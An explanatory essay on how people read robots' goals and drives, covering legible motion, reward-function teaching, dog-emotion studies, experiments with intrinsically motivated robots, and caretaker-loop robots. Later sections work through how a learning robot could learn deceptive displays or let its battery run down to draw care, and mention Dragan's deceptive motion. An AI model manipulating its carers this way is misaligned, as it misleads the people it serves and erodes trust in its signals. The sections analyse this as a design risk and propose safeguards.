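Watching a robot in varied situations helps people infer its drives, because in many situations robots with different drives behave the same way. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway, which keeps to its lane and the speed limit whether it prioritizes safety or getting there quickly. A passenger can tell which it prioritizes only when another car is in the way. Similarly, people can't tell how a home robot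 ranks charge against company while its battery is full.

People can also infer more from a path when they can see the alternatives. In some of Baker and colleagues' mazes, a solid wall stood between the dot and the goals, so the dot had to go round it. In others, the wall had a gap. When the dot went round a wall with a gap, people gave a low probability to the goal straight through the gap. They didn't count the same path round a solid wall against that goal, because the dot had no shorter route. Similarly, if the home robot rolls past its dock on the way to the window, an observer can mostly rule out that it wants to charge.

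Liu and Spelke (2016) describe the assumption that agents maximise rewards and minimise costs, given their beliefs, as a long-standing proposal about intuitive psychology. Liu (2021) cites evidence that infants in their first year already represent other people's goals, the physical constraints on them, what they can perceive and the costs of their actions, though whether infants combine all this into a single theory remains open. An untrained adult therefore brings plenty of skill to watching a robot, but she has practised it on bodies like her own, and a robot's costs may be quite different. A thick rug that she steps over without noticing could stop a machine with small wheels. If she overlooks this, she will mistake the robot's detour round the rug for interest in the bookcase on the other side.

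The observer also needs to know what the robot can sense, because its beliefs depend on that. Suppose the home robot's camera is below the window sill, so it can hear the neighbour talking but can't detect the silent lorry. The chance that novelty would send it to the window might then be 0.1 instead of 0.5, which raises the probability of company from 42 to 73 per cent. A visitor who assumes the robot can see the lorry too will put the probability of company too low. She can avoid this mistake by checking what is visible from the robot's height.

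### Moving so that the goal shows early

A robot can make the observer's job easier by choosing its movements with her inference in mind. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, model that inference using the same principle of rational action. As the robot moves, the observer compares its path with the most efficient path to each goal:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost) × P(goal)

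The extra cost for each goal is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing it, minus the cost of the lowest-cost path from the start. Suppose the home robot is crossing a wide hall, with its dock in the far left corner and its owner's chair in the far right. It swings left early, which makes its whole route 0.5 metres longer than necessary if it goes to the dock and 2 metres longer if it goes to the chair. Counting each metre as one unit of cost and starting from even odds, the observer gives the dock an 82 per cent probability. If the robot had gone straight down the middle, she would still give the dock 50 per cent.

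The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the correct goal:

legibility = ∫ P(correct goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

T is the duration of the whole movement. The weight f(t) shrinks as the robot moves, so a path scores well if it reveals the goal early. For example, we can check the observer's estimate at four moments, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The probabilities are invented, except for the 82 per cent.

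| Path to the dock | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down the middle, then left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Swinging left early | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Dragan and colleagues' experiments supported the models and confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. But the formula assumes that the robot is heading for one of the goals on the list, so it can favor ever wider swings. Someone watching might instead decide that the robot is going somewhere else or has broken down. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) therefore limit how far a path may stray from what an observer would expect. In their studies with novices, legibility increased within the limit, but beyond it the path became confusing and people were significantly less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

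In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports results suggesting that legible motion improves performance and increases trust and comfort when a person and a robot work on a physical task together. Dragan also extends the method to deception, since a robot that can predict what an observer will infer can choose a path that makes the observer infer the wrong goal.

Legible motion reveals only the robot's goal, so even a very legible approach to the window makes it no easier to tell whether the robot wants company or novelty. A designer could apply the same idea to drives by having the robot choose the behaviour that its other drives would be least likely to produce. A lonely robot might wait beside its owner's empty chair instead of at the window, because a robot seeking novelty would seldom wait by the chair.

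### Showing the examples that reveal a priority

Huang and colleagues went beyond goals and tried to teach people a robot's reward function, or at least a feel for its trade-offs. Their robot was a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other car. Its reward function was a sum of five features with fixed weights, including its distance from the other car and how sharply it accelerated. A program searched 21,216 traffic situations for those that would best help an observer infer the correct weights.

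The program needs a model of how the observer learns. An ideal observer would rule out any set of weights under which the car's path was not the best available, and one well-chosen example was enough for such an observer. People can't judge paths that precisely, so the researchers also tried five models of an approximate learner. In the one that worked best, the learner rules out a set of weights only if those weights would have produced a visibly different path.

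After seeing the examples, participants faced six new situations. In each, they chose which of four paths best fitted the car's driving style and said how confident they were. Confidence raised their score when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. Among the 161 people analyzed in the main study, those who saw the examples chosen by the best approximate model scored higher than those who saw the ideal observer's single example (p = 0.025). This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of the five models after seeing how each had done.

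In a follow-up, another 28 people saw the car in eight situations picked at random, as if they had happened to ride along. The carefully chosen examples did better than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23).

Huang and colleagues noticed that people did badly when they had seen only half of a trade-off. People who had watched the car speed up and merge in front of another, but never slow down and merge behind, tended to think that it always merged in front. They did worse than people who had seen neither. When the program also had to include every type of manoeuvre, its examples finally beat the random ones (p = 0.049). That result is barely significant, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. The harm done by one-sided examples seems the more useful finding, although it too comes from a pattern they spotted in the data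 afterwards.

This could easily happen with the home robot. With company just in range and a person in view, its company activation is 25. Its charge activation is 22 when the battery is at 30 per cent and 28 when the battery is at 27 per cent. If nothing else affects the choice, it goes to the person at 30 per cent and to the dock at 27. A new owner who sees both choices, and the battery level each time, can tell that the switch happens between 27 and 30 per cent. If she has only seen the robot come to her, she may believe that it will always choose her, and be puzzled when it leaves for the dock in the middle of a game.

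Choosing what to reveal first also helps when a robot describes its plan in words. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) reports a user study in which a robot stated parts of its plan and people guessed the whole. When the robot began with the most informative parts, people guessed correctly 85 per cent of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions.

### How well people read animals

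People have far more practice reading animals than robots, so how well they read animals gives some idea of what to expect with robots. In a 1946 paper on recognising emotion in chimpanzees, the psychologist Donald Hebb argued that observers depend heavily on knowing how an individual animal normally behaves and noticing when it behaves differently. A chimpanzee sitting quietly at the back of its cage may be calm or sulking, and a keeper who has known it for years is more likely to know which.

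Recent experiments, however, suggest that people judge a dog's emotions more from its situation than from its behaviour. Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University filmed a dog in situations they believed it would like, such as being offered a treat, and dislike, such as meeting a vacuum cleaner. Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals* reports that people could tell the pleasant situations from the unpleasant ones when the surroundings were visible. When the researchers removed everything except the dog from the video, the average ratings no longer distinguished between them.

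In their second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne edited the clips so that the dog seemed to be reacting to something else. ASU News' *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes one pair of clips in which the dog behaves identically. People who saw it seem to react to a vacuum cleaner said it was agitated, and those who saw it seem to react to its lead said it was happy. According to Faunalytics, most participants nevertheless claimed to be judging by the dog's behaviour.

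It is reasonable to use the surroundings, because they supply the starting probabilities in Bayes' rule, and a dog that has just seen its lead usually is pleased. If an observer is 90 per cent sure of this beforehand, and the dog then does something three times as likely in an unhappy dog as in a happy one, she should still be 75 per cent sure that it is happy. But in the first experiment, people seemed to get almost nothing from the dog itself. Perhaps they missed the signs, or perhaps this dog gave few. The researchers had no independent record of how it felt, so they can't tell which.

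The results also seem to conflict with the Budapest study, where people usually labelled the dog's state correctly, though they chose from a list and the dog was acting out set scenes.

Faunalytics reports that people with more experience of dogs were less likely to identify negative states. Hebb's point was about knowing one particular animal, whereas these participants watched a stranger's dog for a few seconds, so the finding doesn't contradict him.

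An observer's own mood may affect these judgments less than people suppose. In the same research, people in a better mood rated the dog's emotions more positively, but that could have many causes. In *Paw-spective shift*, Molinaro and Wynne (2025) tried to produce the effect by using photographs to put students in a good, neutral or bad mood before showing them dogs against a black background. The photographs changed the students' moods, but the 291 people in the analysis rated the dogs much the same whichever set they had seen. In a second experiment, which used materials involving dogs to set the mood, people in the positive group rated the dogs in the videos as sadder, and people in the negative group rated them as happier.

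An experimenter could repeat the editing trick with a robot and know the right answer. She could film the home robot while its charge drive is in control, edit a person into some of the clips and ask viewers which drive is active. If they answer "company" whenever a person appears, they are judging by the surroundings rather than by the robot's behaviour.

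## What people perceived in robots whose motivation was learned

Most of the robots in these recognition tests were controlled by a script, a fixed program or a hidden operator. A robot that is still learning is harder to read, because its response to the same situation may change while someone is watching. If the home robot waits at the front door on Monday and at the back door on Friday, its need for company may not have changed, but a visitor could easily think it has developed a new interest. Researchers have come closest to testing such a robot on people in three experiments at the University of Hertfordshire, all with the same small rolling robot.

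### An adapting robot and a frozen one

In the best known of the three, Scheunemann and colleagues used a toy version of BB8, the ball-shaped character from Star Wars. A two-wheeled vehicle inside the shell makes the ball roll, and a magnet keeps the head facing the way it is going. The robot moved around on a circular table, 91 centimetres across, with a low foam wall at the edge. The 24 participants spent about five minutes with each of two versions of the robot. They could walk round the table and nudge or block the robot with a wand, a light metal tube with a table-tennis ball on the end.

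The researchers asked participants only to find out whether the two robots behaved differently, and gave them no hint of what the robots were trying to do. People who think they know a robot's task tend to judge how well it does that task, which can affect how warm the robot seems.

One robot kept updating its networks throughout the session to raise its predictive information, which is high when its sensor readings are varied but predictable. The other used a network that had adapted in the same way before the experiment and then stayed fixed. It still reacted to nudges, but they couldn't change how it reacted. The experiment therefore compares continued adaptation with adaptation that has stopped. It can't show how either robot would compare with one that had never learned.

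After each session, participants rated the robot on a questionnaire. In the table, a positive difference means that they rated the adapting robot higher.

| Rating | Scale | Median difference | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1 to 7 | 0.83 | 0.33 to 1.33 | .007 |
| Competence | 1 to 7 | 0.00 | −0.58 to 0.83 | .988 |
| Discomfort | 1 to 7 | 0.25 | −0.42 to 1.25 | .287 |
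| Anthropomorphism | 1 to 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 1.20 | .002 |
| Animacy | 1 to 5 | 0.83 | 0.42 to 1.25 | .002 |
| Likeability | 1 to 5 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | .038 |
| Perceived intelligence | 1 to 5 | 0.10 | −0.50 to 0.60 | .715 |

The researchers had predicted the difference in warmth, but had not expected the differences in animacy and in anthropomorphism (how humanlike the robot seems), which are larger relative to the length of the scale. They had also hoped to find no difference in competence, so that competence could not explain the difference in warmth. The median difference in competence was zero, but the interval is wide enough to include a competence advantage as large as the difference in warmth, so the study does not show that people thought the two robots equally competent.

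The participants were mostly university staff and students, and as a group they were not untrained observers. None knew the aim of the study, but eight had a background in human-robot interaction. Asked to rate their familiarity with interacting with robots from 1 to 5, participants most often answered 5.

The warmth score combines ratings for six words: happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional. The researchers did not ask anyone what the robot wanted. The adapting robot measured only its acceleration, its turning speed and the speed of its two motors, so it couldn't distinguish a person's nudge from a bump against the wall. Anyone who rated it as more social was crediting it with an interest in people that it could not have had. Higher warmth scores may therefore mean that people understood the robot's drive less accurately.

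### Movement as a rival explanation

The robots differed in more than whether they kept adapting. The frozen one used the toy's built-in balance controller, which kept it mostly upright and returned it to its heading after a nudge, and it could only roll forwards. The adapting one set the speed of each motor directly, so it could also reverse and wobble. Their sensor inputs were partly different too, and the researchers had set the adapting robot's starting weights by hand so that it would begin with a slow roll like the other's.

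Objects that change speed and direction for no visible reason tend to look alive. Scheunemann and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may have seemed more animate because of the way it moved, its quicker reactions or its intrinsic motivation, and that they can't separate these explanations with their data.

They also say the two behaviours are hard to tell apart by eye. But in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous and Intrinsically Motivated Robots for Sustained Human-Robot Interaction*, Scheunemann (2020) reports that when participants in this experiment were asked whether the second robot had behaved differently from the first, most chose the top answer, "very much so". Their task may have made them alert to small differences. Even so, it seems likely that they noticed the reversing and wobbling, and that this affected their ratings.

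### The robot that seemed suicidal

*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn, 2019) describes the first of the three experiments, in which both robots had the balance controller. Sixteen people spent about ten minutes with each. The robot explored a tabletop with a hill, a pit and one open side, where the participant stood. The researchers told participants that the robot would try to explore the world and itself, and asked them to work out its strategy, if it had one, and to use their hands to keep it from falling off the open side.

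The robot could not sense the edge and often rolled towards it. The researchers had expected people to think it was approaching them, but in the thesis Scheunemann counts only one participant who suggested it might want human attention. Three called the adapting robot suicidal or something close to it. One of them wrote that it "required input not to kill itself" and that this gave the participant more to do.

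The robot had a drive to raise its predictive information, but "suicidal" is the wrong word for it. The interpretation the researchers had hoped for would also have been wrong, because the robot could detect people no better than it could detect the edge. Both mistakes come from assuming that the robot could see where it was going, just as a visitor might wrongly assume that the home robot can see over the window sill.

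The other answers show how little of the robot's behaviour people picked up in ten minutes:

- Seven said that the adapting robot followed the walls or edges, which describes its path but not its motive.
- Four thought that the adapting robot was random, or more random than the other, or that both were.
- Only two noticed that the frozen robot mostly went round in circles.
- Five mentioned how the robots coped with the hill and the pit. The researchers had chosen a rate of adaptation that would get the robot out of the pit within 20 seconds, and they expected this to impress people. One of the five felt sad that it couldn't get out.

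These answers come closest in the series to testing whether people can identify a learned motivation, but the test was not fair because the researchers had already told everyone that the robot's aim was to explore. Someone who wrote "exploring" might only have been repeating the instructions. Those who wrote "suicidal" had either disregarded the instructions or thought that the robot was exploring very badly.

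None of the ratings differed significantly between the two robots. The adapting one scored 0.17 points higher for warmth (p = .346), and the frozen one scored slightly higher for animacy (p = .649). Scheunemann and colleagues later used this pattern to argue that a robot can seem warmer without seeming more alive, so animacy need not explain the greater warmth they found in their second study. The argument is logical, but both differences are so small that chance could easily have produced them.

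### Adaptation that only looks real

The third experiment, which Scheunemann reports in the thesis, handles the problem of movement much better. All three robots controlled their motors directly. One was the adapting robot from the second experiment. Another adapted in the same way but also used the strength of a Bluetooth signal to sense how close the tip of the wand was. The third had the same proximity sensor but replayed network changes recorded during an earlier session instead of adapting to what was happening.

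The replaying robot reacted to nudges, and its behaviour changed over the five minutes, but the changes were replayed from an earlier session and had nothing to do with the person in front of it. If people still found the adapting robots warmer, wobbling alone could not explain the difference.

Thirty-six people tried all three robots, in varying orders. They did not find any robot significantly more animated than another, so the new comparison worked as intended. The table shows the results for warmth alongside those of the earlier experiments.

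| Experiment | People | Adapting robot compared with | Difference in warmth | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | frozen robot, same motor control | 0.17 | .346 |
| Second | 24 | frozen robot, different motor control | 0.83 | .007 |
| Third, without proximity sensor | 36 | replaying robot, same motor control | 0.17 | .389 |
| Third, with proximity sensor | 36 | replaying robot, same motor control | 0.42 | .049 |

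Scheunemann concludes that intrinsic motivation is the main reason why the adapting robots seemed warmer, and that sensing the wand strengthens the effect. The evidence for this is weak. A test across all three robots found a difference in warmth (p = .032), but the only significant result in favour of an adapting robot was just within the usual threshold and would not survive a standard correction for comparing three pairs. The adapting robot from the second experiment, which had seemed 0.83 points warmer than the frozen one, seemed only 0.17 points warmer than the replaying one. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants were different and the replaying robot had an extra sensor. Still, the large difference appeared only when the robots moved differently, which suggests that much of it came from the movement. Continued adaptation may well have a small effect of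 its own, since the adapting robot scored higher in all four comparisons.

People could not clearly tell the adapting robots from the replaying ones. They rated an adapting and a replaying robot as no more different from each other than the two adapting robots were (p = .5 across all pairs). If the difference in warmth between the adapting and replaying robots is real, people felt it without finding the two easier to tell apart. Scheunemann writes that even the experimenter found it hard to tell them apart.

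The ratings did not agree well with one another either. The adapting robot with the proximity sensor scored highest for warmth, but people liked the adapting robot without it more than either of the others, by half a point on a five-point scale. When asked which robot they would choose to interact with again, 13 people picked the adapting robot with the sensor, 11 the one without it and 7 the replaying robot, while 5 had no preference. Chance could explain that spread (p = .41). People tended to choose the robot they had found warmest, but knowing which one that was removes only about 18 per cent of the uncertainty about their choice. Knowing which robot they found most competent removes about 14 per cent, and knowing which they found most likeable removes 6 per cent.

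### A face that follows the learning signal

A learning robot's movements reveal so little that it might do better to display what is happening inside it. Joost Broekens predicted that emotions computed from prediction errors would make a robot's learning easier for its users to understand. In a 2019 position paper, he and Mohamed Chetouani took this further, arguing that a robot may learn less well if its human teacher can't see what is going on, and that simulated emotions could help (as summarised in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, Matarese and Sciutti, 2020).

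Matarese and Sciutti, with two colleagues, tried this on 23 people. Each person taught iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a small child, to point at balls on a table in a particular order. The teacher gave continuous feedback with a joystick, from −100 to +100. In one session the robot simply pointed. In the other it gave three extra cues:

- Its face reacted according to whether its prediction error was positive, negative or neutral.
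- When it was unsure, it moved its hand about in mid-air before pointing.
- It looked at the ball it had chosen before pointing at it.

With the plain robot, teachers on average began their feedback about halfway through the pointing movement. With the expressive robot, they began as soon as it looked at a ball. This is good evidence that the robot's gaze let them anticipate which ball it would choose. But they could have recognised that goal without knowing anything about the robot's prediction error, which only its face displayed.

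People gave negative feedback while the robot's hand was wavering, strongly if the choice turned out to be wrong and slightly even if it was right. Matarese and Sciutti suggest that the teachers had noticed that the robot needed help, but the teachers might also have responded negatively because they disliked the hesitation.

After the expressive session, people rated the robot higher on its ability to feel pleasure and joy, and on anthropomorphism, animacy and likeability. Matarese and Sciutti conclude that an emotional response is enough to make a robot transparent to its teacher. Their results don't show that the face makes it transparent, because all three cues changed together and gaze seems to have had most of the effect. They report no test of whether a teacher could tell from the face that an outcome was better or worse than the robot had predicted. According to the survey *Emotion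 in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), users in a 2000 study found an on-screen agent more convincing when emotion influenced its actions, but that also doesn't show that they understood the agent.

### When exploring looks like failing

People who watch a learning robot often doubt that it is learning. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) reviewed 816 statements from earlier research in which observers tried to interpret the behaviour of learning agents. Many mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all". Those who saw randomness were partly right, since a learning robot does try some actions at random. Others missed gradual improvement or attributed a success to an accidental movement.

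A third group misjudged the robot's priorities, the error closest to misreading a drive. One observer decided that avoiding furniture was "clearly a primary goal" and then had to explain why the robot kept getting stuck on it. If the robot's values were still changing, its behaviour may have reflected an early, poor estimate of what each action would lead to. An observer who treats such behaviour as a settled preference will get the robot's priorities wrong, even if she watches carefully.

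None of these studies asked people to identify or predict a learned drive and then checked their answers against the robot's records. An experimenter could do this with two copies of the home robot. One would learn in a house where company arrives at the front door, and the other in a house where it arrives at the back. Each person would watch one copy for ten minutes in a new house with both doors, then predict which door it will wait at when it is next lonely. If at least 15 out of 20 people chose correctly, that would be fairly good evidence that they had noticed something the robot had learned, since guessing produces a score that high only about 2 per cent of the time.

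Hilpert and colleagues are working on the more basic problem of showing that a robot is learning. They propose a signal called Insight, which averages the size of the robot's recent prediction errors and ignores whether each one was positive or negative:

insight = (|error₁| + |error₂| + … + |errorₙ|) / n

The home robot's evenings in the hall and the doorway illustrate this. The errors for the first four evenings come from the same sums as before, with two steps each evening. On the fifth evening, nobody comes home.

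| Evening | Error on reaching the doorway | Error after waiting there | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 5 (nobody comes) | 4.5 | −18.8 | 11.6 |

The signal is high while the robot has a lot to learn and falls as the visits become familiar. An owner who saw the signal on the second evening would know the robot was learning from its trips to the doorway, even if it still seemed to wander. Hilpert and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated cleaning robot. At first the signal peaked where the robot received rewards, and as it mastered the task, the peak moved back towards its first steps.

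Hilpert and colleagues have evaluated the signal only in simulation, so nobody yet knows whether a teacher would recognise it as insight. The signal also doesn't show whether a surprise is good or bad. In the example, it is strongest on the evening when the robot waits in vain, because the robot learns as much from a large disappointment as from a large pleasant surprise. They designed it this way deliberately, to show how much the robot is learning. An owner who wanted to know whether the robot had found the company it was waiting for would need a second cue that showed whether the error was positive or negative.

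## What people's responses teach the robot

If the owner of the home robot learns that it waited by the door in vain, she may feel sorry for it and come home earlier the next evening. Her return satisfies the robot's drive for company, and a robot that learns from such results can find out which displays of need bring people to it.

### The caretaker loop

When a drive leaves its range, the robot shows it. If a person notices and does something that brings the drive back into range, the robot gets a reward. It then raises its estimate of that display's value and becomes more likely to use it next time.

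Breazeal planned Kismet around this loop, with infant and caretaker as her model. In 1998 she wrote that the robot was to learn how to "manipulate the caretaker into satisfying its internal drives", as babies do. She cites experiments suggesting that in the earliest exchanges the mother supplies all the meaning, because the baby doesn't yet know how its cries affect her. The mother responds consistently, as if each cry meant something, and this lets the baby discover which sounds get which response. Gradually, each mother and baby settle on their own distinct cries for pain, fear and attention.

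Kismet never learned from these exchanges in the published experiments, and in 2003 Breazeal still listed such learning among the next steps. She expected people to help it learn by treating it as if it already understood them, since this would make their behaviour more predictable. She could test only how people responded to the robot.

### Repeating it until the face changes

The five women who spoke to Kismet could use English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian between them because the robot classified their tone of voice, not their words. Each had to signal when she felt the robot had got the message. All of them repeated themselves, with variations, until they saw the expression they were waiting for. If the wrong one appeared, they often tried again in an exaggerated tone. They also noticed degrees of expression, such as a small smile or a wide grin, and several adjusted their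 voices to make the expression stronger or weaker.

Sometimes the robot and a woman scolding it copied each other. The robot dipped its head, so she lowered hers and scolded it more ominously, and it drooped further, until both were slumped. Several women felt guilty at the robot's sad face, immediately stopped scolding and turned to the experimenter with an anguished look.

If Kismet had been able to learn, and scolding had counted as a penalty, it would have had an incentive to look sad as early as possible. That is speculation, but the study does show that a display can change people's behavior within seconds. It can't show how much of that change was due to the face, because nobody spoke to a Kismet whose face stayed still.

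### Caring for a needier robot

In *Eliciting caregiving behaviour in dyadic human-robot attachment-like interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012) put AIBO, Sony's robot dog, on a children's play mat. The robot had an internal variable called arousal, which rose when it met things it had not yet learned to recognise. When arousal got too high, the robot barked, flashed its lights and looked around for a human face. Stroking its back or showing it a face calmed it down. The robot learned its surroundings considerably faster when an experimenter answered every call than when the experimenter mostly left it alone.

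The researchers then took two versions to the Science Museum in London. The "needy" one reacted quickly and called often, while the "independent" one was slower and called less. Twenty-one adult visitors spent three minutes with each one and rated both versions out of five.

| Rating | Needy robot | Independent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 |
| Ease of interacting | 3.45 | 2.09 |
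| Reactivity | 3.43 | 2.16 |
| Willingness to assist it | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Autonomy | 2.67 | 3.55 |

The visitors clearly enjoyed the needy robot more, but the evidence that they cared for it more is weaker. Hiolle and colleagues report the difference in willingness to assist as significant at the usual level of .05, but their F value of 4.2 corresponds to a p of about .054. The robot's touch sensors recorded no significant difference in contact. An independent coder who watched the videos found less rough or restrictive handling of the needy robot, but the difference in affectionate gestures was not quite significant (p = .07).

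The needy robot was also more responsive than the other one, and people may have liked it for that reason. They didn't have to work out what it wanted, because the researchers had told them beforehand what its barks and lights meant and how to calm it.

In that experiment the robot's neediness was fixed. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014), in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, let it change with the caregiver's behaviour. Their robot, a small humanoid called Nao, explored objects on a table and kept an estimate R of how responsive its caregiver was, between 0 and 1. At each step while it was calling for help, it updated the estimate:

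if comfort arrives: new R = R + 0.03 × (1 − R)

if it doesn't: new R = R − 0.03 × (1 − R)

The estimate then determined how long the effect of comfort lasted, partly through a time window:

time window = 3 + 7 × (1 − R)

When R is at its starting value of 0.5, the window is 6.5. It shrinks to 3.7 if R rises to 0.9 and grows to 9.3 if R falls to 0.1. Comfort therefore wears off sooner when people answer the robot's calls, and the robot calls again sooner. In a typical run, the robot became needier as the experimenter answered every call for about 150 seconds, then more independent after the experimenter ignored the next two calls.

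This isn't necessarily bad for the robot. In a separate comparison on a crowded table, a needy version took 170 seconds to walk through the objects twice, while an independent one took 140, but the needy one learned them more thoroughly. The adaptive version had only five runs, all with an experimenter as caregiver, so the runs show that the mechanism works but not how the robot would turn out in a family.

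In this design, learning never changes what triggers the robot's call. A well-tended robot needs comfort more often, but it still calls only when its arousal is high, so an observer can read a call as a sign of high arousal.

### How a learner's gaze changes its teacher

People who teach a robot also respond to what it shows them. Andrea Thomaz and Breazeal studied this with a computer game in which people trained a simulated robot, Sophie, by giving it rewards and guidance. In one version, Sophie's gaze showed what it might do next. People then gave less guidance when the robot was certain and more when it was uncertain, according to the website CogSci Summaries. *Sophie's Kitchen*, the MIT Media Lab's project page, recommends that learning agents show their intentions this way to get the best training from people.

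The same thing happened with a physical robot, Leonardo, which was learning to work a panel with a lever, a toggle and a button. Breazeal (2009) reports in *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people* that teachers waited for the robot to make eye contact before giving the next hint. They fitted their hints to whatever it was looking at, and helped more when it displayed a need for help by looking back and forth between several options.

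Sophie's learning rule treated rewards as feedback on what it had done, but teachers also used them to steer what it would do next. They gave more praise than criticism from the start, when Sophie was getting many things wrong. Breazeal takes this as a sign that they wanted to encourage it. If a robot counts praise as reward and people praise it because it looks lost, it may learn to look lost.

A robot could probably seem eager to learn without much difficulty. For *Impact of nonverbal robot behaviour on human teachers' perceptions*, Aliasghari and colleagues asked 167 people online to imagine that they had taught a robot a task, then showed them the robot practising. Its gaze, arm speed and pauses affected how confident and how eager to learn it seemed. The study didn't measure teaching, so it doesn't show whether people would have taught an eager-looking robot differently.

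### When the wrong display works better

Suppose the home robot has two displays. It looks at the front door when it needs company and at its dock when it needs charge. Its owner is busy and responds to the first display only 40 per cent of the time. But she worries about the battery, so she responds to the second 90 per cent of the time, carries the robot to its dock and stays to fuss over it.

One afternoon the robot's company level is 30, which is 20 points below its range, and its battery is nearly full. A visit of twenty minutes would bring company back to 50, whatever the reason for the visit. If the robot is free to choose its display, and we ignore what it loses while waiting, these are the values it will learn:

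| Display when lonely | Chance that the owner comes | Reward if she comes | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the door | 0.4 | 20 | 8 |
| Looks at the dock | 0.9 | 20 | 18 |

The robot will learn to look at its dock when it is lonely, because that movement has been followed by more company than the alternative. It has no concept of what the owner believes and no plan to mislead her.

The display is now much less informative. A robot that runs short of company six times a day and of charge twice used to look at the dock twice a day, only when it needed charge. After learning, it looks at the dock eight times a day and needs charge only a quarter of those times. The owner keeps finding the battery full, so she stops hurrying. The robot has no reason to switch back until she responds to the dock display less than 40 per cent of the time, and by then she is also ignoring most of the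 real warnings.

In this example, the robot at least needs something when it calls. If an engineer had added a bonus of 10 points for every five minutes of company to make it friendlier, it would also have learned to look lonely and call when it needed nothing. At a company level of 78, when it has had all the company it needs, the robot would gain 7 points from a five-minute visit instead of losing 3.

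### What keeps animal signals honest

Biologists call animal signals honest or deceptive without implying that the animal intends anything. A signal is honest if it reliably accompanies the condition it seems to indicate, and deceptive if the sender benefits because others respond as though the condition were present when it isn't.

Young birds in a nest are the standard example. Hungrier chicks generally beg harder, and parents bring them more food, so every chick seems to have a reason to exaggerate. Biologists have proposed several reasons why begging still reflects hunger. Begging uses energy and can attract predators, so it may be worthwhile only for a chick that is really hungry. A chick also shares genes with its parents and siblings, so it loses something if it takes food they need more. Other signals are physically hard to fake, such as the deep croak of a large toad, which a small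 toad can't easily produce.

A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest shows what happens when these limits are weaker. It is unrelated to its foster parents and has nothing to lose if they exhaust themselves. Its rapid calls sound like a whole brood of warbler chicks and get the warblers to feed it. The warblers can't protect themselves by ignoring begging, because then they would starve their own young.

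The home robot is more like the cuckoo than the warbler chick. Looking at the dock uses almost no energy, the robot loses nothing if it wastes the owner's time, and its body can produce either display equally well. To keep its signals honest, the designer has to provide the limits that evolution provides in animals.

### Tying the display to the drive

The most direct safeguard is to tie the display to the drive by a fixed rule that learning can't alter. The robot looks at its dock whenever its charge is below 40 and at no other time. Kismet's expressions followed from its internal state in this way, and so did the calls of the robots that Hiolle and colleagues built.

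A robot can still exploit a fixed display, because it may learn to produce the need. Suppose company is at 30 and charge is at 42. If the robot stays off its dock for another five minutes, charge drops to 39 and the dock display comes on. The robot loses 1 point of reward because charge is now 1 point below its range, but it has a 90 per cent chance of a visit worth 20. The display is accurate because the battery really is low, but the robot let it run down.

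The owner can remove the incentive. If she puts the robot on its dock and walks away, the dock display brings charge but almost no company, so its value to a lonely robot falls towards zero. Responding more often when the robot looks at the door would also help. But she has to know what she is teaching the robot, and most people would find it easier to follow their sympathies.

An engineer can also log the robot's displays and check what share of each kind appears while its drive is out of range. In the example with free displays, that share fell from 100 to 25 per cent. This check would miss a robot that lets its battery run down, because all of its displays would be accurate. The engineer would also need to look for times when the robot passed up a chance to charge.

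If every display is fixed, the robot can't work out signals with its owner as a baby does with its mother. A robot in the home of someone hard of hearing should learn that flashing a light works better than chirping. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot learn whether to use sound or light, but to fix which drive the signal stands for.

### Companions that ask for care

Panasonic's Nicobo, a round, knitted robot that went on sale in 2023, takes almost the opposite approach. According to Nippon.com's *The Nicobo Robot Companion*, it speaks a kind of baby talk so that owners have to wonder what it wants. The idea came from a Professor Okada, who advocates "weak robots" that bring out people's helpfulness. He compares the effect to a dog owner trying to interpret a bark, and says the search for meaning makes the robot endearing. But a dog owner can often check her guess by filling the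 bowl or fetching the lead. Okada's case for the baby talk depends on the affection it produces, whether or not owners guess correctly.

Panasonic has sold more than 10,000 Nicobo robots. One owner, Suzuki Fumiyo, said she felt sorry for her Nicobo on its own and bought two more, at ¥65,000 each, to keep it company. Her sympathy is not evidence that the robot needed company. Masuda Yōichirō, who leads the project, says that Nicobo learns from time spent with its owner and gradually changes how it acts. Casio says its Moflin robot may express loneliness when its owner neglects it. Both claims come from the makers, and neither is a finding about what the robot has learned or whether its displays match anything inside it.

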